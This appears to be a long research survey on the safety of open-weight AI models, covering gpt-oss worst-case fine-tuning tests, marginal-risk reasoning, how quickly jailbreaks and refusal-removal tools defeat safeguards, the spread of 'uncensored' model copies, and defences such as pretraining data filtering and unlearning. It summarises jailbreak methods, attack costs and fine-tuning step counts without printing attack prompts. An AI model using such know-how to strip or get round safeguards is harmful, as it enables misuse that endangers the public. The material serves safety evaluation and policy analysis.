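
METR counts these five urgent items as implemented. As METR reads the model card, OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including nine of the 12 marked urgent.

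One of the urgent suggestions OpenAI turned down concerned attackers who use several models. An attacker might use a strong closed model for most of a project and an open one only for the parts that the closed model refuses. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to measure how well gpt-oss could fill those gaps. OpenAI replied that the exercise would reveal little because closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. This is probably true of the tests it had, but it doesn't settle how well gpt-oss could fill the gaps in real malicious tasks.

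METR's sixth urgent item was the most important, and OpenAI only partly addressed it. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored 28% on ProtocolQA, but they cannot check what score would have stopped the release.

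### Better data and later tools

The worst-case estimate by Wallace and colleagues shows only the most that one well-equipped team could achieve by August 2025. They acknowledge that their training sets were small and covered some skills poorly, that their tools were basic, and that an attacker might gain something by adding back the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. In the model card, OpenAI describes its cybersecurity results as probable lower bounds on the model's capability.

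The table suggests which improvements would matter. After the researchers had removed the refusals, adding a web browser raised the tacit-knowledge score by more than eight points, while the specialist biology training added less than one. On ProtocolQA the two contributed about equally. A browser is separate from the weights, so anyone can attach a better one, or some other better research tool, after the release. The developer can't test the model with those tools in advance because they don't exist yet.

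Other ways of getting more out of the model did little. In biology, having several copies answer and taking the most popular answer didn't help. In cybersecurity, none of the extra methods that the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again, using the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, $k$ is the number of attempts, and $\alpha$ describes how independent the attempts are. If $\alpha = 1$, each try is a fresh chance. A smaller $\alpha$ means that a model which has failed once will probably fail again in the same way. For example, with $p = 0.1$ an attacker with fully independent tries would reach a 75% success rate after about 13 attempts, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ it would take about 173.

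Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their own results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They think someone using their own machines to search public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but that needing so many would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

The model's failures in cybersecurity were mostly failures of general competence. It managed its time badly, misused its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues think this is why specialist training helped so little. A later attacker might do better with improved methods for training agents of any kind, since these would address the same faults.

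OpenAI also tested a limited range of attacks, consisting of further training and some better tooling. Tse and colleagues want developers to test other changes to a model, including merging it with another model and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. METR points out that a biology start-up could, without malice, retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the result, which other people could then misuse. OpenAI had placed this scenario outside the scope of the review.

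An attacker in 2026 who has better data and tools has no particular reason to use them on gpt-oss, because stronger open-weight models are now available. That makes gpt-oss less of a concern, but only because open-weight models in general have become more capable.

### When the baseline rises

OpenAI's second argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools pose. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding a new one prevents little harm. The argument is sound but limited, because a release's marginal risk depends on when it is assessed.

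OpenAI began the study by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than an unaltered R1-0528, and Wallace and colleagues put the lead at about three to five points when both models could browse the web. Partway through the study, two other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI ran its own comparisons and found that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss, which supported its conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. The two companies' releases had strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss within weeks.

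The comparison was uneven, mostly to OpenAI's disadvantage. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. Even so, gpt-oss was significantly better than all three on TroubleshootingBench, before and after the malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, in its version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes the net new harm as "limited".

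Small increases in risk can accumulate across releases. Suppose every developer regards a lead of three points on a test of hazardous capabilities as too small to matter. Ten releases, each three points better than the last, would raise the best open model's score by 30 points without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. In OpenAI's scheme, the High threshold sets the limit on absolute risk, which is another reason it matters that outsiders can't see where the threshold is.

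Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how a developer can use earlier open releases to help justify a new one. To decide whether to release its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, Meta compared it with three open models that represented what was already available, including gpt-oss-120b. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, Meta's model solved 10 and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. Meta concluded that its model added no frontier risks beyond those already present in the ecosystem.

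The baseline has since risen considerably. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools in August 2025. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), published less than a year later, gives 40.1% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on the text-only questions. The test conditions may differ, and scores on a general test are weak evidence about biology in particular. But a developer that relied only on marginal risk could now justify releasing a far more capable model than OpenAI could then.

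Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues, even small open models could reach High. OpenAI's two arguments would then conflict. Once one open model had reached High, another at that level would fail the test of absolute risk but add little to what people could already download. The important decision would have been to release the first such model.

Marginal risk also depends on who the user is. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, recommends that a reviewer name the groups affected and list the substitutes each already has. A well-funded laboratory that can run the largest open models gains little from a smaller one with the same scores, but the smaller model may be the first of its kind that someone with a single graphics processor can use. gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80-gigabyte processor, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 do not. Wallace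 and colleagues compared only scores, and they list ease of use and ease of fine-tuning among the factors they left out.

### Which other developers have run such tests

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing before release what the model could do with its safeguards removed. They chose the language models for their survey in October 2025, and at least two other developers have since reported testing altered versions of their models.

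Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on biological, chemical, cyber and other tasks. It found that these versions provided no help beyond what existing open models offer. The company does not call either model a frontier model, so Casper and colleagues' statement may still be correct as worded.

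Judging by its published account, Thinking Machines ran a lighter test than OpenAI. The company describes removing refusals, but not training the models to be better at dangerous tasks. It gives no scores for the altered versions, so readers cannot check the result. It also based its release criterion entirely on marginal risk. Besides benchmark scores, it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

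*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar practice for Apertus, a Swiss open model. Before each release, the developers test the candidate models for malicious uses, such as help with weapons or disinformation, both unmodified and with their refusals removed. They also give early access to outside specialists, including the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, which assesses chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities.

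Meta did not include malicious fine-tuning in its tests of the Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It plans to include such tests in future. The omission may have affected its results. Meta noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it, which could be a side effect of safety training. It saw several of these "soft refusals" from gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the hardest Cybench challenges. OpenAI had reported that the same model never refused in OpenAI's own cyber tests. If safety training did cause the refusals, the gpt-oss-120b score that Meta used as a baseline was too low, and the Code World Model's score may have been too low as well.

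OpenAI thus tested against an attacker with millions of dollars and a training team, while Meta tested against one who could only type prompts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies this as a general gap, since misuse evaluations are often opaque and developers have no systematic way to describe the attackers they have in mind. Meta's assumption seems harder to defend for an open-weight model, because a malicious user doesn't need to know how to retrain a model if someone else has already done it and shared the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

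## How fast safeguards fail after release

People who want a model without refusals can usually wait for someone else to make one. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, found that altered versions of popular open-weight models appear less than three days after release, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Other published times range from ten minutes to a few hours, but they measure different things.

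### What "defeated within hours" can mean

Time-to-defeat is the time someone needs to get past a model's safeguards. It means little unless whoever reports it says what counts as getting past them. The easiest result is one harmful answer, which may depend on luck or on that particular request. A reusable jailbreak works on most harmful requests, so other people can copy it and expect the same result. FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. Tampering produces an altered copy of the model that no longer refuses, which its maker can save and share with others, who can then use it without a jailbreak.

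The measured time to failure also depends on when counting starts. Elapsed time runs from release to the first successful attack, so it depends on how many people try and how soon they begin. Working time is how long the attacker spent on the attack. A model's safeguards might last a month because nobody tried to break them, then fail after ten minutes of work. A release can also have two dates. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark, notes that Moonshot AI began hosting Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, any user could look for a jailbreak, but nobody outside the company had the weights to tamper with.

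A useful report also gives the attack success rate and how much ability the model kept. In *Illusory Safety*, a FAR.AI study, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) altered DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 model. One altered version refused only 1.7% of harmful requests and had a harmfulness score above 93%, higher than that of the version they chose to report. But when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the answers were significantly worse.

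Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, build this check into the measurement. They try many attacks on a model and keep the most harmful result that leaves the model's general ability mostly intact:

$$H^{*} = \max_{a} H(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(a) \ge 0.9\,U_0$$

Here $H(a)$ is the harmfulness of the model's answers after attack $a$, scored from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. $U(a)$ is the altered model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and $U_0$ is the original model's score. Attacks that lower the score by more than a tenth of $U_0$ don't count.

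In the table below, "independent" means the tester made neither the model nor a tool for removing safeguards.

| Date | Model and attack | Time | Result | Ability kept | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 model, altered weights | Not reported | Harmfulness score rose from 6% or less to over 80% | Typically detailed answers, some with reasoning | Independent (FAR.AI) |
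| September 2025 | K2-Think, prompts | Within hours of release | One published example | Not measured | Independent (Adversa AI, a security company) |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompts | About 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work | 98–100% attack success | Nearly all | Independent (FAR.AI) |
| 2026 | Llama 3.3, altered weights | Under 10 minutes of work | Answered questions that the original refused | Not measured | Independent (Financial Times) |
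| 2026 | Gemma 4, altered weights | Within 90 minutes of release | No rate given | Not measured | Self-reported (a tool's author) |
| Summer 2026 | An Alibaba model, altered weights | Copies online within a day of release | One tested copy complied with several dangerous requests | Not measured | Independent (Tech Against Terrorism) |

Only the DeepSeek-V4-Pro test has a time, a success rate and a measure of retained ability.

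### Jailbreaking K2-Think and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI found a weakness in K2-Think hours after its release, as Çıtak (2025) reported in *UAE’s new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release*. The model's visible reasoning revealed information about its safety rules. SecurityWeek describes one example in which K2-Think ended up explaining how to hot-wire a car, but gives no success rate.

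The example shows that a jailbreak existed, but not how reliably it worked or whether it would have worked on requests about weapons. K2-Think had already received a middling score in its developers' own jailbreak tests, so it isn't surprising that someone jailbroke it quickly. Polyakov thinks most mainstream chatbots are less exposed because they don't show users their full reasoning, but a downloaded copy doesn't have that protection.

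FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much more informative. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) first sent the model plain harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every one, so a benchmark of such requests would have given it a perfect score. The researchers then tried three jailbreaks that require no advanced knowledge of machine learning. One took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded on 100% of requests. The others took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded on 99.6%. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

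The 15-minute jailbreak, also the oldest, had been shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked on V4-Pro unchanged. The 15 minutes is therefore the time it takes to reuse a known attack. Measured from V4-Pro's release, the time-to-defeat was effectively zero, because the attack was already public. DeepSeek could have caught this by testing known jailbreaks on V4-Pro before release.

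Struppek and colleagues ran their test through DeepSeek's own API. Any filters DeepSeek had there didn't stop the attacks, so a downloaded copy is probably at least as vulnerable.

### Copies with the refusals removed

The Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal dose of poison. The Irish Times also published the investigation, under the title *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

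The ten minutes refers to the time spent doing the work. Meta had released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so the test can't show how soon after release someone first managed this. The hardware claim is a little surprising because Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The newspaper doesn't say whether it compressed the model or rented a machine.

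The developer of the same tool told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He already had the software, which would partly explain the speed. He also has an interest in making his tool look effective, and the article gives no success rate for the altered Gemma. The claim is still plausible, because a newspaper removed the safeguards from a different model in less than ten minutes. In its reply, Google did not dispute the claim and called this kind of alteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

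Llama 3.3 is not a reasoning model, so the result may not carry over to one. An attacker who alters a reasoning model has to remove the refusals without breaking the reasoning, and the failed version in *Illusory Safety* shows how this can go wrong. Murphy and colleagues found a version that largely avoided the problem. The 70-billion-parameter R1 model refused almost every harmful request before they altered it. Afterwards it refused very few, had a harmfulness score above 80%, and typically gave detailed answers. Only some of those answers included reasoning, though, so the attack may still have removed part of what made the model useful.

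The researchers also looked for topics on which the safeguards held up better and found none. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the altered models answered even the most frequently refused request seven times. OpenAI, with a larger team and better tools, got a similar result when it removed the refusals from gpt-oss. Neither study reports how long the work took.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including some from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. For every model, at least one attack reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 while staying within the 10% limit on lost ability. This includes five models that had extra training meant to resist such attacks. The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, so someone who made a single attempt would often do worse.

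*Guardrails Under Test* says that large models are harder to alter and that the process can damage them. But it reports that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. According to the article, nobody outside Moonshot AI can say how well the newer and larger Kimi K3 would hold up.

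Anthropic tested an altered version of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, and found that it complied with every harmful request, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). (The report dates the test to September 2025, which must be a mistake, because Z.AI did not announce the model until August 2026.) Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 could write a working exploit for a known browser flaw in 12% of attempts. 何 doesn't say whether the altered version kept that skill. If it did, it would have real hacking ability and would not refuse harmful requests.

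### Closed models fail too, but the failure is easier to contain

People jailbreak closed models too. Researchers jailbroke xAI's Grok-4 within 48 hours of its July 2025 launch, according to the OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025). Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models and found that open and closed models scored similarly when their safeguards were still in place.

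The cost of finding a jailbreak varies widely among closed models. For FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers used an automated toolkit to run several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models, then estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

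These costs can't be converted into the minutes FAR.AI reported for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because one test measured an automated search and the other measured a person's effort. But some jailbreaks that worked on the weaker closed models used material anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. A badly defended closed model may therefore be nearly as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Safeguards on the best-defended models have improved quickly. The time testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This 40-fold increase comes from two models released six months apart, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the strongest safeguards take longer to defeat only for certain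 kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI researcher says the second model took over seven hours. He credits the improvement to companies' effort and investment, and sees no evidence that smarter models resist jailbreaks on their own. AISI had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

Closed models are vulnerable to a similar kind of tampering when companies sell fine-tuning services, which let customers train a private version of a model without having its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Murphy and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro through such services, and all three then had harmfulness scores above 80%, as did R1.

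*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open-weight models would not address the more basic problem of fine-tuning itself. It is right that open and closed models share this weakness, but a company that sells fine-tuning can still control what happens afterwards. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the closed models, although a more sophisticated attack might get around it. The company can also delete the altered version or close the customer's account. Safeguards can first fail as quickly on a closed model as on an open one, but an altered copy of an open model can stay in use for years.

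### How one altered copy reaches many people

Removing a model's refusals takes some skill, but using the altered copy takes very little. For example, if the removal takes 90 minutes and 4,000 people download the result, that is less than a second and a half of work per download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves. Their lack of skill hardly matters once someone else has published an altered copy.

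*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) traced how uncensored models spread on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged versions, or about 2.4 for each original. Repackaging mostly means compressing a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer. It is usually done by someone other than the person who altered the model, since only 24% of the original makers also repackage models. One maker's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies on other people's accounts, so deleting the originals would have left most of the available versions online.

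Making the originals has also become easier. People needed to understand a model's internals to remove its refusals this way until late 2025, when a new tool automated the process. According to 10a Labs, the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month before the tool's release to about 338 afterwards, and the number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The largest models are still too big for most people to run themselves, but companies can host altered versions for them. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, an American start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards within a month of the model's release, and advertised it for offensive cyber work that other models refuse. Customers of such a service don't need to know how to alter the model.

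### Counting the copies

The best evidence of growth in the number of models with safeguards removed comes from an NPR report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered with one common removal technique. In May 2026, it listed over 6,000. Some of the increase may come from people switching methods, because this technique has also become more popular than other ways of removing safeguards.

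Other counts are hard to compare with these because each covers something different. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning to look for altered models, including ones without an obvious label. According to 何, Transformer, a publication about AI, counted models with any of three tags that advertise missing safeguards.

| Counted by | Period | What they counted on Hugging Face | Number |
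|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2024 | Models altered with one technique | About 600 |
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | Altered models found by machine learning | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals and repackaged copies | 11,635 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered with one technique | Over 6,000 |
| Transformer | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Late September 2026 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

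The jump from 6,500 in July to 29,000 in September almost certainly comes from a difference in definition. If the larger figure includes repackaged copies at the rate 10a Labs found, it would represent roughly 8,500 original models. A weakness of the 10a Labs count is that a language model sorted the search results and no person checked the sorting.

Altered models are also a small share of what Hugging Face hosts. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models, or less than 2%.

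A few altered models account for most downloads. Lin and colleagues found an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million. The developer of the tool that the Financial Times used says that people have made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 each. Nobody has independently confirmed his figures.

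### What these numbers say about harm

One user can download a model many times, and automated systems download models too, so download counts don't show how many people use a model. A model's label also doesn't guarantee that it will comply with unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for the originals, so the altered models still refused about a quarter. The two models stripped of their safeguards in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied more often, at rates of 89% and 100%.

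Many of these models are also too small to be much help with difficult crimes. In the 10a Labs data, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Tech Against Terrorism's score for one such model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 once someone had removed its safeguards. But a small model that complies with every request can still give bad advice, and the organisation points out that this score measures only how readily a model helps, not whether anyone could use the answer.

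10a Labs came closer to measuring use by searching GitHub, a code-sharing site, for software that relied on altered models. It found 1,643 applications and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, when it became easier to install and run models locally. The surge in altered models came several months later, so the number of altered models is a poor guide to how much people use them.

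Models altered so that they don't refuse requests have some legitimate uses. Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and police can use an altered model to simulate a terrorist plot. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people shouldn't treat an altered model as harmful simply because it doesn't refuse. He cited his company's use of open-weight models to investigate a break-in.

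There is little direct evidence of harm. Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist chatbot but no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it studied. NPR found only anecdotes, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. *Guardrails Under Test* mentions more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths, but this count covers AI tools in general.

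The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can monitor a model running on someone's own computer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic runs Claude as a service and could examine the accounts, which helped it discover that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Records of AI misuse will therefore tend to feature hosted models, even if altered copies cause a fair share of the harm.

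## Safeguards designed to survive changes to the weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it, so the value of a safeguard inside an open-weight model depends on how hard the safeguard is to undo. Researchers have tried three main ways to make safeguards harder to undo. A developer can keep hazardous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. It can try to remove the knowledge after training (unlearning). Or it can leave the knowledge in place and train the model so that later attempts to change its behaviour fail.

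Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by how many fine-tuning steps it survives. In each step, the attacker shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to fit them. A safeguard that survives 10,000 steps looks stronger than one that fails after 50, but the count also depends on the batch size, the quality of the examples and how well the attacker chose the training settings.

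### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of data filtering. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data and the safeguards. They wanted to keep useful knowledge about biological weapons out of the filtered models while preserving ordinary knowledge.

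The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 91% of the pretraining documents passed this check and needed no further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous. The filter could therefore remove instructions for making a pathogen but keep a leaflet on how diseases spread. Because a simple text search handled most of the data, the classifier used only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model did.

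The models O'Brien and colleagues tested had cruder filtering than this design suggests. For the main 500 billion tokens, they removed every document the blocklist had flagged, or 8.42% of the total, from both filtered models' data. The classifier affected which flagged documents were kept for only one of the two models, and only in the final 50 billion tokens. The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little, so they also removed many harmless documents.

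To measure the knowledge that remained in the models, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers made two stricter versions. In one of them, the possible answers are never shown side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. Their scores did not fall overall on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

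The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid the post-training defences, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. This second result is useful for a firm that wants to adapt a model to its own business without weakening its safeguards.

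Ten thousand steps still require little computation. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost roughly $170 at $5 per processor-hour. The hourly rate is from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which tested the same idea on protein sequence models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made those models worse at viral proteins, with a larger effect in larger models, and left their performance on other proteins intact. One full attack run in that study cost about $50.

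The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) concedes that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run several thousand. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data, rather than computing costs, to be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a hazardous dataset relates to an attack's success.

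### When the hazardous information is in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. A non-expert would find each question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

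Circuit breaking, a post-training defence that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, made the filtered models fail these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

How serious this is depends on how much the model helps someone who already has the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could read the results themselves, so the model may offer little extra help. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that the same may be true of language models. If so, filtering would still make a model a worse research assistant, though they know of no direct test on large models. The question matters more for reasoning models that can browse. In OpenAI's worst-case study, a web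 browser improved gpt-oss's performance on one biology test much more than specialist training did.

The same property can be an advantage for a hosted model, because a company could keep sensitive reference material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for vetted researchers. The developer of a downloaded model can't control what users connect it to.

### The weaker filtering of gpt-oss

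OpenAI also filtered the data for gpt-oss, with much less encouraging results. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous biosecurity knowledge and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. After removing refusals from both models, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests but did not have the same reduction in data. If the filtering had made a difference, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

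Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. That is a fair description of what OpenAI did, but the result is weak evidence about more thorough filtering. A fact that appears in many documents will probably survive when only half of the dataset is removed. The comparison was also looser than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models and OpenAI had no copy of gpt-oss trained on the full data. Wallace and colleagues draw a more hopeful inference from the same result. They reason that if halving the biology data had so little effect, an attacker who put the data back might not gain much either.

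Outsiders can't determine why the two efforts differed so much. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering hazardous material, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can only get from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which require no special facts. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues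 treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

Only a developer that trains a model from scratch can use this defence. K2-Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so its starting weights already contained whatever that model had learned about weapons or hacking.

### Unlearning, and suppression during pretraining

Unlearning changes the weights of a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to push its internal activations towards a random direction on hazardous text and keep them close to their original values on ordinary text. Circuit breaking is similar, except that it makes the new activations on hazardous text as unrelated as possible to the old ones. In principle, an attacker should then have to teach the model the subject again.

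Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps, so attackers need to do very little. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A likely explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability without removing it, so a little more training brings the ability back.

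O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents to be wrong, then mixed these versions into the final phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the vocabulary from them to guess better.

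A newer approach starts the suppression much earlier. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting them.

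They measured resistance as the number of tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for the largest model, with both changes relative to the unfiltered model. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so an increase is bad.

| Defence | Change in loss on general text | Change in loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed to recover |
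|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | 100,000 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | +0.06 | +1.13 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression required about 20 times as much work from the attacker as filtering alone, while unlearning increased the work by less than half. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, from about three times at 113 million parameters. Its main drawback was damage to biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep, and every defence in the table caused some damage there.

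A model of this size saw roughly 20 billion tokens in pretraining, and the attacker needed only about 0.01% as much text to undo the strongest defence. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to 305 million. The gap is so wide that the two studies almost certainly measured different things. A model can improve at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to pass WMDP-Bio. Medicine also appears throughout ordinary text, which makes it harder to filter out.

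### Training a model to resist modification

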